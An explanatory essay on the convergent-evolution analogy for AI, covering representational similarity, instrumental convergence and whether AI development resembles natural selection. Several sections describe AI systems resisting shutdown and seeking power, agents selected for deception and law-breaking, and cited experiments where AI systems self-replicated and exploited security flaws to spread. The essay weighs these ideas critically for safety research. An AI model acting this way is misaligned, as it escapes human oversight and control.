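# Where the convergent-evolution analogy fails for AI: selection, design and shared ancestry

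## What convergent evolution shows, and how the idea is applied to AI

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of similar traits in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Biologists treat it as evidence about what an environment favours. If animals with separate histories repeatedly evolve the same trait, that trait is probably useful in that environment. Some AI researchers now reason the same way about neural networks, the systems of adjustable numerical weights on which modern AI runs. Separately trained models often organise their inputs in similar ways, and several theorists expect AI agents with very different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals. These researchers argue that if many models end up alike, there must be a general cause. The strength of this argument depends on how far the conditions that make it work for animals also apply to AI.

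### Sharks, dolphins and hooves

Sharks and dolphins have much the same body shape, but their ancestors did not. Dolphins descend from animals like *Pakicetus*, a four-legged mammal, and sharks from the acanthodians, a group of early fish. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) attributes the resemblance to hydrodynamics. Both animals have to move fast through water without wasting energy, and drag affects a fish and a mammal in the same way. The dolphin could not have simply kept the shape of a distant fish ancestor, because its more recent ancestors were four-legged for a long time.

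Kulveit and Hadshar regard hooves as weaker evidence than dolphin-shaped bodies, even though hooves are far more common. They say hoofed animals all inherited their hooves from one common ancestor. This kind of inherited similarity, called homology, shows only that hooves have not been very harmful to the animals that have them.

Suppose a lineage has a one-in-twenty chance of picking up a useless trait by accident. If three species inherited the trait from one ancestor, the accident had to happen only once, so the odds are still one in twenty. If three lineages acquired it separately, it had to happen three times, and the odds of that by luck alone are one in 8,000. Three species have the trait in both cases, but the number of independent origins differs, meaning the number of times the trait arose without being copied or inherited from another lineage.

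Allard and Kumar (2026), in *The genetic foundations of convergent traits*, likewise call independent acquisition compelling evidence that adaptation, rather than random drift, produced a trait. They also describe how easily this inference goes wrong at the level of genes. One scan of mammalian proteins reported signs of convergence among echolocating species at more than 200 places in the genome. Other researchers then ran the same kind of test on species that don't share the trait, grouping cows with echolocating bats, and found similar levels of convergence. A count of genetic similarities is therefore weak evidence of adaptation without an estimate of how many would arise by chance.

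Whether a trait counts as convergent also depends on the level at which it is described. Sharks and dolphins both build their similar outline around an inherited backbone. Squid, which hunt in the same sea but have no backbone, have not come to look like sharks. Kulveit and Hadshar use the term "basin" for the set of starting points from which a pressure moves a lineage towards the shared outcome, and a backbone seems to be one requirement for being in this basin. Allard and Kumar give examples at a finer level of detail. Many high-altitude birds have separately evolved haemoglobin that binds oxygen more tightly, mostly through different mutations in each species. The protein is homologous, the tighter binding is convergent, and the mutations are mostly neither. A claim of convergence therefore needs to specify which feature is meant and what the lineages already had in common. *Contingency*,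 a follow-up to Kulveit and Hadshar's essay, applies this to AI safety by recommending that people who expect many AI systems to share a dangerous feature ask what that feature depends on.

### From animals to machines

Kulveit and Hadshar begin their case for applying convergent evolution to AI with a thought experiment. Alien scientists from another universe have digital models of Earth's animals and some of their evolutionary history, but know nothing of our physics. They could probably work out a fair amount about water from the cases of convergence alone. Kulveit and Hadshar think people are in roughly the same position with intelligence, since they have examples of it but no laws. They think repeated outcomes in biology might reveal pressures that would also act on an AI system.

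Multicellular life arose independently at least 11 times, perhaps because specialised cells that exchange services outdo generalists. A similar pressure might lead groups of AI systems to combine into larger ones. Higher intelligence also arose several times, among primates, crows, whales and elephants, all social animals. If the need to model other minds drove this, it would matter for how AI develops.

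Kulveit and Hadshar grant that biology is very different from AI. But they argue that evolution has also produced circuits for control and information processing over billions of years, and that solutions that recur there could reflect limits on any system that does such work. A trait that also recurs in cultures, economies and technologies would be even more likely to appear in AI. They are cautious about particular cases, noting that most animals are not strongly goal-directed and that some convergences AI safety researchers take for granted may not extend to advanced AI.

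*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) applies the analogy to the designs that engineers choose. It lists 14 architectural features that different research groups invented three or more times. It counts five inventions of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input against one another, or four under a stricter rule that requires different fields of application and no authors in common. These counts are decent evidence of what engineers find useful, but weaker evidence that the inventions were independent, because researchers who have never written a paper together may well have read the same papers.

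### Representations that resemble one another

Most of the current argument concerns the representations of trained models. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a model uses to encode an input. When a language model receives the word "dog", each artificial neuron in a given layer responds with a number, and the list of those numbers is the model's representation of "dog" at that layer. Comparing two models' lists entry by entry is pointless, because the twelfth neuron in one has no particular relation to the twelfth in the other. Researchers instead measure what Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University, in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, calls "the similarity of similarities". For example, if "dog" is near "cat" and far from "jellyfish" in one model, they check whether the same is true in the other.

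Studies in this literature often use two scores to compare networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, measures how closely the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network match those in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's closest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over the inputs. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues matched corresponding layers in networks that had started from different random weights. They also found that networks trained on different image collections had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones.

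*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) generalizes from scattered findings of this kind. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and models recover more of the reality behind them as they improve.

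Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that varied in architecture, objective and training data. Those that did well across a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed more from one another. The team then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. The resemblance was still modest, with the overlap reaching 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real difference. The choice of similarity measure has since become part of the dispute, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, citing a re-measurement by Gröger and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

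Huh and colleagues use a phrase from biology, "selective pressures", for the causes of convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. Larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to come close to the best one, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple fits to their data, more strongly as they grow, which should keep a model with billions of weights from settling on an elaborate solution of its own.

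They also work out the claim mathematically for an idealised world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each sensor, whether it yields pixels or words, records every event without losing anything. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Training then drives the similarity between the representations of two observations a and b towards

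log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. The quantity is large when two things turn up together more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect. Since a lossless sensor leaves all these probabilities unchanged, a model that learns from pictures and a model that learns from text arrive at the same table of similarities.

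Huh and colleagues accept that the derivation strictly holds only when sensors lose no information, and real sensors do lose some. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought the language models closer to the vision models, as one would expect if missing information accounted for some of the difference between them. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, is more sceptical. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained much the same information by design, and that most of what we meet in the world does not translate so well between images and text.

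Supporters have still grown more confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it doubts that the models alone can explain the match, because a representation also depends on the inputs at which it is measured. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) makes perhaps the best case for the analogy, based on the similarity between artificial networks and brains. To the objection that both learn similar features because they take in similar images and solve similar problems, the paper replies that they develop very differently. Natural selection, growth and local changes at the synapses shape a brain under tight energy limits. A network has computing power to spare and is shaped by gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly changes a model's weights in the direction that most reduces its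 error. If both yield similar representations, a common constraint looks likelier than an accident of either process. This is a good reply to anyone who attributes the similarity to the training method, but it does less to rule out similar images as the cause.

### Concepts that the world favours

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, came to a related idea from physics. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that many different minds will learn certain concepts because of how the world is structured. A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only the gear's angle of rotation. In a closed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the position and speed of every particle, but the energy, the volume and the number of particles stay predictable. Any mind that has to predict things at a distance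 would do well to keep those few quantities and drop the rest.

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems have such short summaries, these summaries are the concepts that people use, and a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same ones. Only the third is about convergence, and in 2021 Wentworth presented all three as claims still to be tested, with tools that did not yet exist. The third claim allows some minds to lack concepts that others have. People on a tropical island, for example, may never form the concept of snow. But Wentworth argues that natural concepts are discrete, so two minds that share one will not have subtly different versions of it.

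A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted this strong form, given how much human cultures and academic fields differ in their concepts. The reader also pointed out that a model trained on pictures with English captions is rewarded for learning English speakers' concepts, because they help it predict the captions. Its concept of "tree" would then match ours because we wrote the captions, whether or not the concept is a natural one, which complicates any test of the hypothesis.

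In the same discussion, Wentworth connects natural concepts with goals. Information relevant to many things in many places is likely to be relevant to whatever a given agent cares about.

### Goals that help with almost anything

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, made the case with a chess robot. If the robot values only chess and can foresee that it won't play once it is switched off, it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to want more energy and more machines.

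Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the argument. He wrote that one might predict a very intelligent machine's behaviour from what its designers meant it to do, from the motives it inherited if it began as a copy of a human mind, or from reasons that nearly any goal would give it. He based instrumental convergence on the third. The paper opens with a warning against reading evolved motives into AI. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it evolved, but an artificial mind need not.

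Researchers observed that representations resemble each other and then looked for a cause, whereas they inferred instrumental convergence from a cause rather than from a survey of lineages. The argument for instrumental convergence could therefore be sound before any machine had behaved that way. Biology can illustrate the conclusion, since many unrelated animals avoid death, but the argument does not depend on biology. Showing that AI training is nothing like natural selection would therefore do little to weaken it. Omohundro similarly contrasts evolution and markets, which act only on weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting now, with a machine that examines its own design and could remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

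Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* challenges the argument's reasoning. Something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one, because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. Gallow then supposes a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices those desires would tend to favour. He finds that the agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve the desires it has and keep more choices open for later, but he finds no general tendency to survive or acquire resources.

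Observation matters again for finding out whether actual AI systems reason this way. A count of models that resist being shut down would be the same sort of evidence as a count of matching representations, and the models would need independent origins just as much.

People who accept the biology can still disagree about whether making an AI system is enough like natural selection for the analogy to hold. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more from above. People can also disagree about whether the cases are independent. Models with a common source, such as the same training data or parent model, may be alike because of that source, just as hoofed animals are alike because of shared ancestry. Huh and colleagues themselves say that models could be similar partly because the AI community shares preferences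 and designs for the same hardware.

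## Whether AI training and development resemble natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit the traits that made their parents successful. *The Selfish Machine* points out that none of these conditions depends on DNA, so the process could run in software as well as in cells. In AI, it might occur within a training run, as gradient descent changes the weights of one model, or over months and years, as developers and users copy and modify some models and abandon others.

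### Inside a training run

Gradient descent has no parents or offspring, but its arithmetic comes close to that of selection. Take a model with a single weight, θ, whose error is θ², so that the best possible weight is 0. At θ = 3 the slope of the error is 2θ, or 6. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by an amount equal to the slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is

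3 − 0.01 × 6 = 2.940.

Now take a population of animals that differ in one inherited trait, also called θ, and suppose that each animal's number of offspring is proportional to exp(−θ²). Animals closer to 0 leave more young. Biologists have an approximate equation for how far one generation of selection moves the population's average:

change in the mean ≈ heritable variance × slope of log fitness.

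Heritable variance measures how widely the animals differ in ways that they pass on. Log fitness here is −θ², and its slope at 3 is −6. If the trait is normally distributed around 3 with a variance of 0.01, the equation gives a change of −0.06, the same as the gradient step, which puts the new mean at 2.94. The true new mean is 3/1.02, or about 2.941. Heritable variance scales the size of the change, as the learning rate does in gradient descent. If every animal is at exactly 3, the variance is zero and the population stays at 3, however much better a lower value would be. Gradient descent would still move a single model at 3, because it calculates the slope and doesn't need a better-performing variant to select.

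Selection matches gradient descent only under certain conditions. Log fitness has to equal the error with its sign reversed, and the population has to be narrow enough that the slope is nearly the same for all its members. With a learning rate and a variance of 1 instead of 0.01, gradient descent jumps from 3 to −3 without reducing the error, while the population moves to 1. Something also has to replenish the variation that selection uses up. Without mutation, the population in the example loses half its variance in 50 generations and reaches 1.5, whereas 50 gradient steps bring the model to 1.09. With many traits, a population changes most in the traits that vary most, while plain gradient descent applies one learning rate to every weight.

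Even where the numbers agree, a training run lacks many features of biological evolution. It has one set of weights rather than a population, no mutation, and no lineages that split into species. It also usually has no competitors in a shared habitat. A fixed set of training data doesn't get harder when another model masters it, whereas a gazelle's life gets harder when cheetahs become faster. A single run therefore fails Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. It does resemble selection in moving by small steps towards whatever scores better, which might be enough to make two separate runs end up alike. But a training run has no obvious counterpart to traits that biologists explain by rivalry, such as the tricks of parasites.

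### Selection among models

Competition arises once there are many models. Developers build on the successful ones and drop the rest, so all three of Lewontin's conditions seem to hold. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small population designed to meet these conditions. Twenty AI agents, all running on the same language model, spent 25 rounds on arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. Each answer earned an agent 100 units of currency. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

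One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged agents for every token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. Their output fell by about half, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Some of the surviving prompts told the agent to be "a silent calculator". The model needs to write out its working to get such arithmetic right, so selection against length was unintentionally also selection against accuracy. The agents never learned the payment rule or how they had done, so they couldn't have been scheming.

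Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed agents at random, and accuracy drifted from 38% to 67%. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that rewording alone may make prompts more careful. The collapse in the token market was in the opposite direction to that drift, which makes selection a convincing explanation for it.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Their shared terseness within each of those runs is therefore homology, meaning similarity inherited from a common ancestor. The evidence that the market favoured terseness is that it recurred across runs, although even separate runs shared a model and an initial prompt.

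### Competition or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that a similar process is happening outside the laboratory and favours worse traits. He expects companies and armed forces to adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals. An agent that may break the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will tend to do better and people will copy it more. Hendrycks expects the same of agents that deceive, gather power and resist being switched off. He calls these traits selfish because they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. Altruism does evolve in nature, mostly among relatives or animals that can return favours, but Hendrycks doubts that advanced AI systems would have either relationship with us. AI generations could also pass far faster than biological ones.

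*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but denies that selfishness follows. It uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which a population can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, including how faithfully its members copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they multiply without mutating.

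AI development looks like a marginal case of natural selection in several of these respects. Animals mostly inherit from their parents, but an AI company can take ideas from any competitor, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can also replace a whole design instead of changing it gradually. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to foresight, because people choose which variations to try and, above all, which to keep. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sees a similar difference even where AI systems build their own successors, because they would design their descendants rather than rely on random mutation as DNA does.

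Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better comparison. An animal usually counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differential reproduction, yet breeders have made many of them meek by killing the aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and bred pit bulls for aggression. A domesticated AI could also be dangerous, since an army could breed one to kill, but its traits would depend on what its breeders wanted. On their view, Hendrycks shows that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection but draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

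A market can still produce results that nobody in it wants. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation, which shows that competition need not reduce safety. Competition made flying safer because passengers, courts and regulators punished accidents. The Lockerbie bombing, for example, exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. However, a fault in an AI system may be easier to miss than a plane crash. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, a token market with human-made rules still ruined a trait that the rules didn't price. Breeding can also produce unintended traits, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention crops that turned poisonous.

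### When selection would be undirected

The dispute widened in April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Evolvable AI*, a paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry). *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates this with his own distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem. It is a closed digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and it has produced parasitic programs and others that parasitize them.

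Müller and colleagues think some current methods are getting closer to such an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a language model to rewrite coding agents and tests the new versions. Boudry replies that this is still selective breeding, because people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents are used to produce new ones.

A deeper disagreement is whether humans keep control of what they breed. Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait helps the cow or the maize escape human control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains, could make a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control.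 But a chess program can't act outside the game or form a view of its operators, so it hardly tests whether more intelligent AI would be harder to control.

Müller and colleagues also object that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, which looks to them more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, did most of the domestication in history, and that such varied preferences make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so rare catastrophic faults may go undetected. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, acknowledges this risk but points out that dog breeders worked without knowing any genetics.

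The two sides largely agree on the conditions for undirected selection. AI systems would have to copy themselves without human supervision, differ in ways that they pass on to their copies, and compete for something scarce, such as computing time or money. Both sides expect this to be dangerous and want to prevent it. They also agree that a failed attempt to wipe out such systems would favour the ones best at evading control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. *The Selfish Machine* adds that AI systems that escaped human control but planned their own descendants would still not be evolving blindly.

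Researchers disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines. They say that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that the abilities could allow it to start. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, and expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say it will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

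### Convergence without natural selection

The argument from convergence can survive even if Boudry and Friederich are right that AI development is only marginally Darwinian. Convergence needs a process that improves designs and a constraint that separate designs share. Natural selection is one such process, and gradient descent and deliberate engineering are others. Dolphins became streamlined because ancestors slowed by drag left fewer young. An engineer can reach a similar shape for a submarine through calculations and tank tests, because submarines face drag too. When Boudry discovered that the AI researcher Eric Drexler had independently developed many of the same arguments, he jokingly called it "a case of convergent evolution", although natural selection had not produced the similarity.

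The objection therefore only slightly weakens the claim that models converge on similar representations. That claim assumes that training rewards good prediction and that the world limits the ways to predict well, and neither assumption depends on births and deaths.

The objection is more serious for predictions about which traits will recur. Selfishness is common in wild animals because those that look after themselves and their kin nearly always leave more descendants. If developers and customers select AI systems, the recurring traits should be the ones they want. Finding that many separately built assistants are all polite and obliging would then be evidence about the market for assistants, but not much evidence about intelligence in general.

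### Whether a drive to survive needs selection

Boudry goes further and argues that a drive to survive comes from selection rather than intelligence. In animals, intelligence and the drive to survive go together because intelligence evolved in creatures that were already trying to stay alive. In an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, he says they are "decoupled" in AI, so intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it. He thinks a wish for self-preservation must come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

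*What Does AI Want?* attributes some of the confusion to the word "goal". An animal has a deep urge to preserve itself in every situation, whereas a program's goal is narrow and depends on the task, and a language model does nothing when nobody is using it. Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. If the deceptive markings on a moth's wings work, the genes behind them spread. Nothing comparable happens when a deployed language model misleads a user, so Boudry regards the model's behavior as the appearance of deception, picked up from human writing.

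Defenders of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different aims lead to the same intermediate ones, reply that planning is enough to make a machine protect itself. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off for the same reason. Boudry's argument gives good grounds to doubt that such a robot would value survival for its own sake, but it doesn't rule out survival as a step in a plan. *The Selfish Machine* treats instrumental convergence as outside its scope. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry objects only briefly that the idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

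In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the planning argument. Like Gallow, he distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue. He adds that the argument for an existential threat needs an even stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent with several values may turn down a useful means to one of them. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

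People often fill this gap by arguing that developers will build AI with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals aren't enough to make a system dangerous. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would threaten nobody. The known failures are real but mostly involve simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Thorstad expects more capable systems with broader training to make fewer such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognise the problem when asked about it, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task when nobody asks.

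Thorstad also examines a mathematical defence of instrumental convergence by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who count how many ways of assigning values to outcomes would lead an agent to avoid being switched off. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places where it could stay. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, and shutdown is best in only two of them. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that options which keep more possibilities open tend to be optimal under most such reassignments of value.

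In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. With ten such states and the same two places in the room, the best outcome is in Dreamland in five out of six assignments. If the counting method is sound, developers could avert the danger by offering agents Dreamland. But a sensible agent might see that these states amount to much the same thing, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

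Thorstad's other main objection concerns how agents acquire their values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes wouldn't make it any likelier. The likelihood depends on how an agent learns its values. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to learn at least that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues' model cannot test this expectation because it does not include training.

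## Whether models resemble one another because of what they share

An animal's environment is separate from its ancestry. Sharks and dolphins both live in water, but neither inherited its shape from the water. A model's training data can act as both environment and ancestor. The model adapts to the data because training rewards it for predicting them, and it also copies from them, sometimes word for word. If two models learned from the same web pages, their similarity could therefore be convergence, as between two lineages in one habitat, or homology, as between two descendants of one text.

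Models may share a trait because they were trained on the same data, or because their data describes the same world. A good way to separate these readings is to ask whether the trait would return if different data about the same world replaced the shared data. Suppose two models both place "Paris" close to "France", and both repeat the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. If one of them were retrained on other documents, it would probably place "Paris" close to "France" again, because almost any large collection of text reflects that Paris is the capital of France. It would repeat the myth only if the new documents happened to contain it.

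Whether models resemble one another because of shared training data is a matter of degree, since some replacements for that data would change more than others. New English web pages would still reflect the habits of English speakers. Finnish pages would remove those habits but keep the interests of people who write online, and measurements from scientific instruments would remove most of those interests too. Models would probably still learn a concept such as money from Finnish pages, but not from weather station readings. Researchers can also ask whether a resemblance would remain if a shared architecture or parent model were replaced.

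### Shared data and shared tasks

In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and controlled how much each pair had in common. In one set of experiments, both models had the same architecture, task and amount of data, and only the proportion of shared training examples varied. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the line fitted to the results rose from a CKA of 0.45 with no shared images to 0.57 with all images shared. For language models trained on Shakespeare, it rose from 0.80 to 0.87.

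Most of the similarity was therefore already present at zero overlap. This is limited evidence for convergence, because both sets of photographs came from the same collection, with the same categories, and both networks had the same design. The result shows that two models can end up alike without seeing the same pictures, but not that they would after seeing different kinds of pictures.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained two language models on collections of text from sources such as Shakespeare, children's stories and encyclopaedia articles, and varied how many collections the models shared. On text that neither model had seen, the fitted CKA was 0.58 when they shared no collections and 1.00 when they shared all of them. When the researchers had divided only Shakespeare between the models, the corresponding rise was from 0.78 to 0.85. Changing the kind of text seems to matter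 much more than changing the examples. These figures are rough because the individual results were widely scattered. The paper's 2026 conference version also reports weaker trends for language generation than for classification.

Li and colleagues built a set of images that could be labelled in different ways, and trained pairs of classifiers on identical images. The fitted CKA was about 0.01 when the two classifiers shared none of the task and about 0.65 when they shared all of it. If data simply passed its features on to every model trained on it, as an ancestor would, the classifiers with different tasks should have been much more alike. The result favours the convergence reading, because a model's task is closer to a selective pressure than to an inheritance.

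Developers choose the tasks, and nearly all language models begin with the same one, predicting the next token of human text. Their similarity might reflect this choice as much as it reflects the world. Li and colleagues also compared only small models with the same architecture, so their experiments don't show how much of the similarity at zero overlap came from the architecture.

### Shared architecture

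Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tried to measure how much architecture contributes to similarity by comparing language models before training. Untrained models have random weights, so any similarity between them must come from their design and the inputs. Usama and Chang compared 14 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average similarity (CKA) was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data.

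CKA alone can't support this conclusion, because a few large differences among the inputs can dominate the score. Suppose two models each represent an input by two numbers. One number is +2 or −2 and marks which of two broad groups the input belongs to. The other is +1 or −1 and distinguishes inputs within a group. If the models agree completely about the groups and have nothing in common within them, CKA comes to

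2⁴ / (2⁴ + 1⁴) = 16/17, or about 0.94.

Usama and Chang's problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, so a model could score well by separating the problems by benchmark. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports this effect in vision models. When the pictures cover many categories, differences between categories dominate CKA, and restricting the pictures to dog breeds reveals disagreements that the broader comparison hid. The models that matched best under CKA were those with the least capacity, not those from a particular architecture family. Researchers at EPFL found that CKA mostly stopped rising with model size once they corrected it for chance, but nearest-neighbour overlap remained significant.

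Nearest-neighbour overlap is harder to inflate in this way, and in Usama and Chang's experiment it was, like CKA, higher for untrained models than for trained ones. Untrained models shared about three of each problem's five nearest neighbours, and trained models shared about two. The greater similarity of untrained models is therefore probably real. It probably arises because a random network changes its input only slightly, so problems with similar wording stay close together in every untrained model.

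Even if untrained models are more alike than trained ones, that doesn't show that the similarity of trained models is left over from before training. Training could replace the initial similarity with a weaker one of a different kind. To show that trained models merely keep their initial similarity, one would have to find that they agree about the same neighbours as they did before training. Usama and Chang's other figures also make the contrast between trained and untrained models less clear. Trained models had a CKA of 0.944 in their middle layers, higher than the untrained average, but only 0.274 in the later layers, where they compute an answer. Whether training makes models more alike may depend on which layers one compares.

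### Copying from other models

Models can also inherit traits from one another. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to pass on a useful skill. A skill acquired this way did not originate independently. Other traits can be passed on unnoticed, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment by Cloud and colleagues that gave the effect its name. A teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers also developed a preference for owls, although the sequences never mentioned them.

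Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different initial weights. They also explained mathematically why a common start should help. In a simplified version, the student has weights w, and the teacher has weights w + d, where d is the small change that made it love owls. For any input, let g be the slope of the output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·d. A step of gradient descent that reduces this difference moves the student by a positive multiple of (g·d)g. The overlap between that movement and d is a positive multiple of (g·d)², which can't be negative. So even an input unrelated to owls moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it. If the two models start far apart, d is no longer small and the argument fails.

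Blank and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. They found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a single fixed direction added to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns nearly the same direction from the numbers. They think the effect fails between different models because the models represent concepts differently. This failure is compatible with convergence, since two models could arrange all their concepts in the same pattern and still use different neurons for them. A direction copied from one would then mean nothing in the other.

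*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that a common starting point greatly helps a student model pick up its teacher's preference, but isn't necessary. The researchers used two families of openly available language models, Pythia and OLMo, which include versions that differ in only one respect, such as their initial weights or the order of their training data. They trained teacher models to favour an animal, had them write numbers, removed unsuitable sequences and trained students on the rest. Control students learned from numbers written by a model without that preference. The table gives the proportion of students that became more likely than every control to name the animal, and how much those students gained over their matched controls.

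| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
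| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

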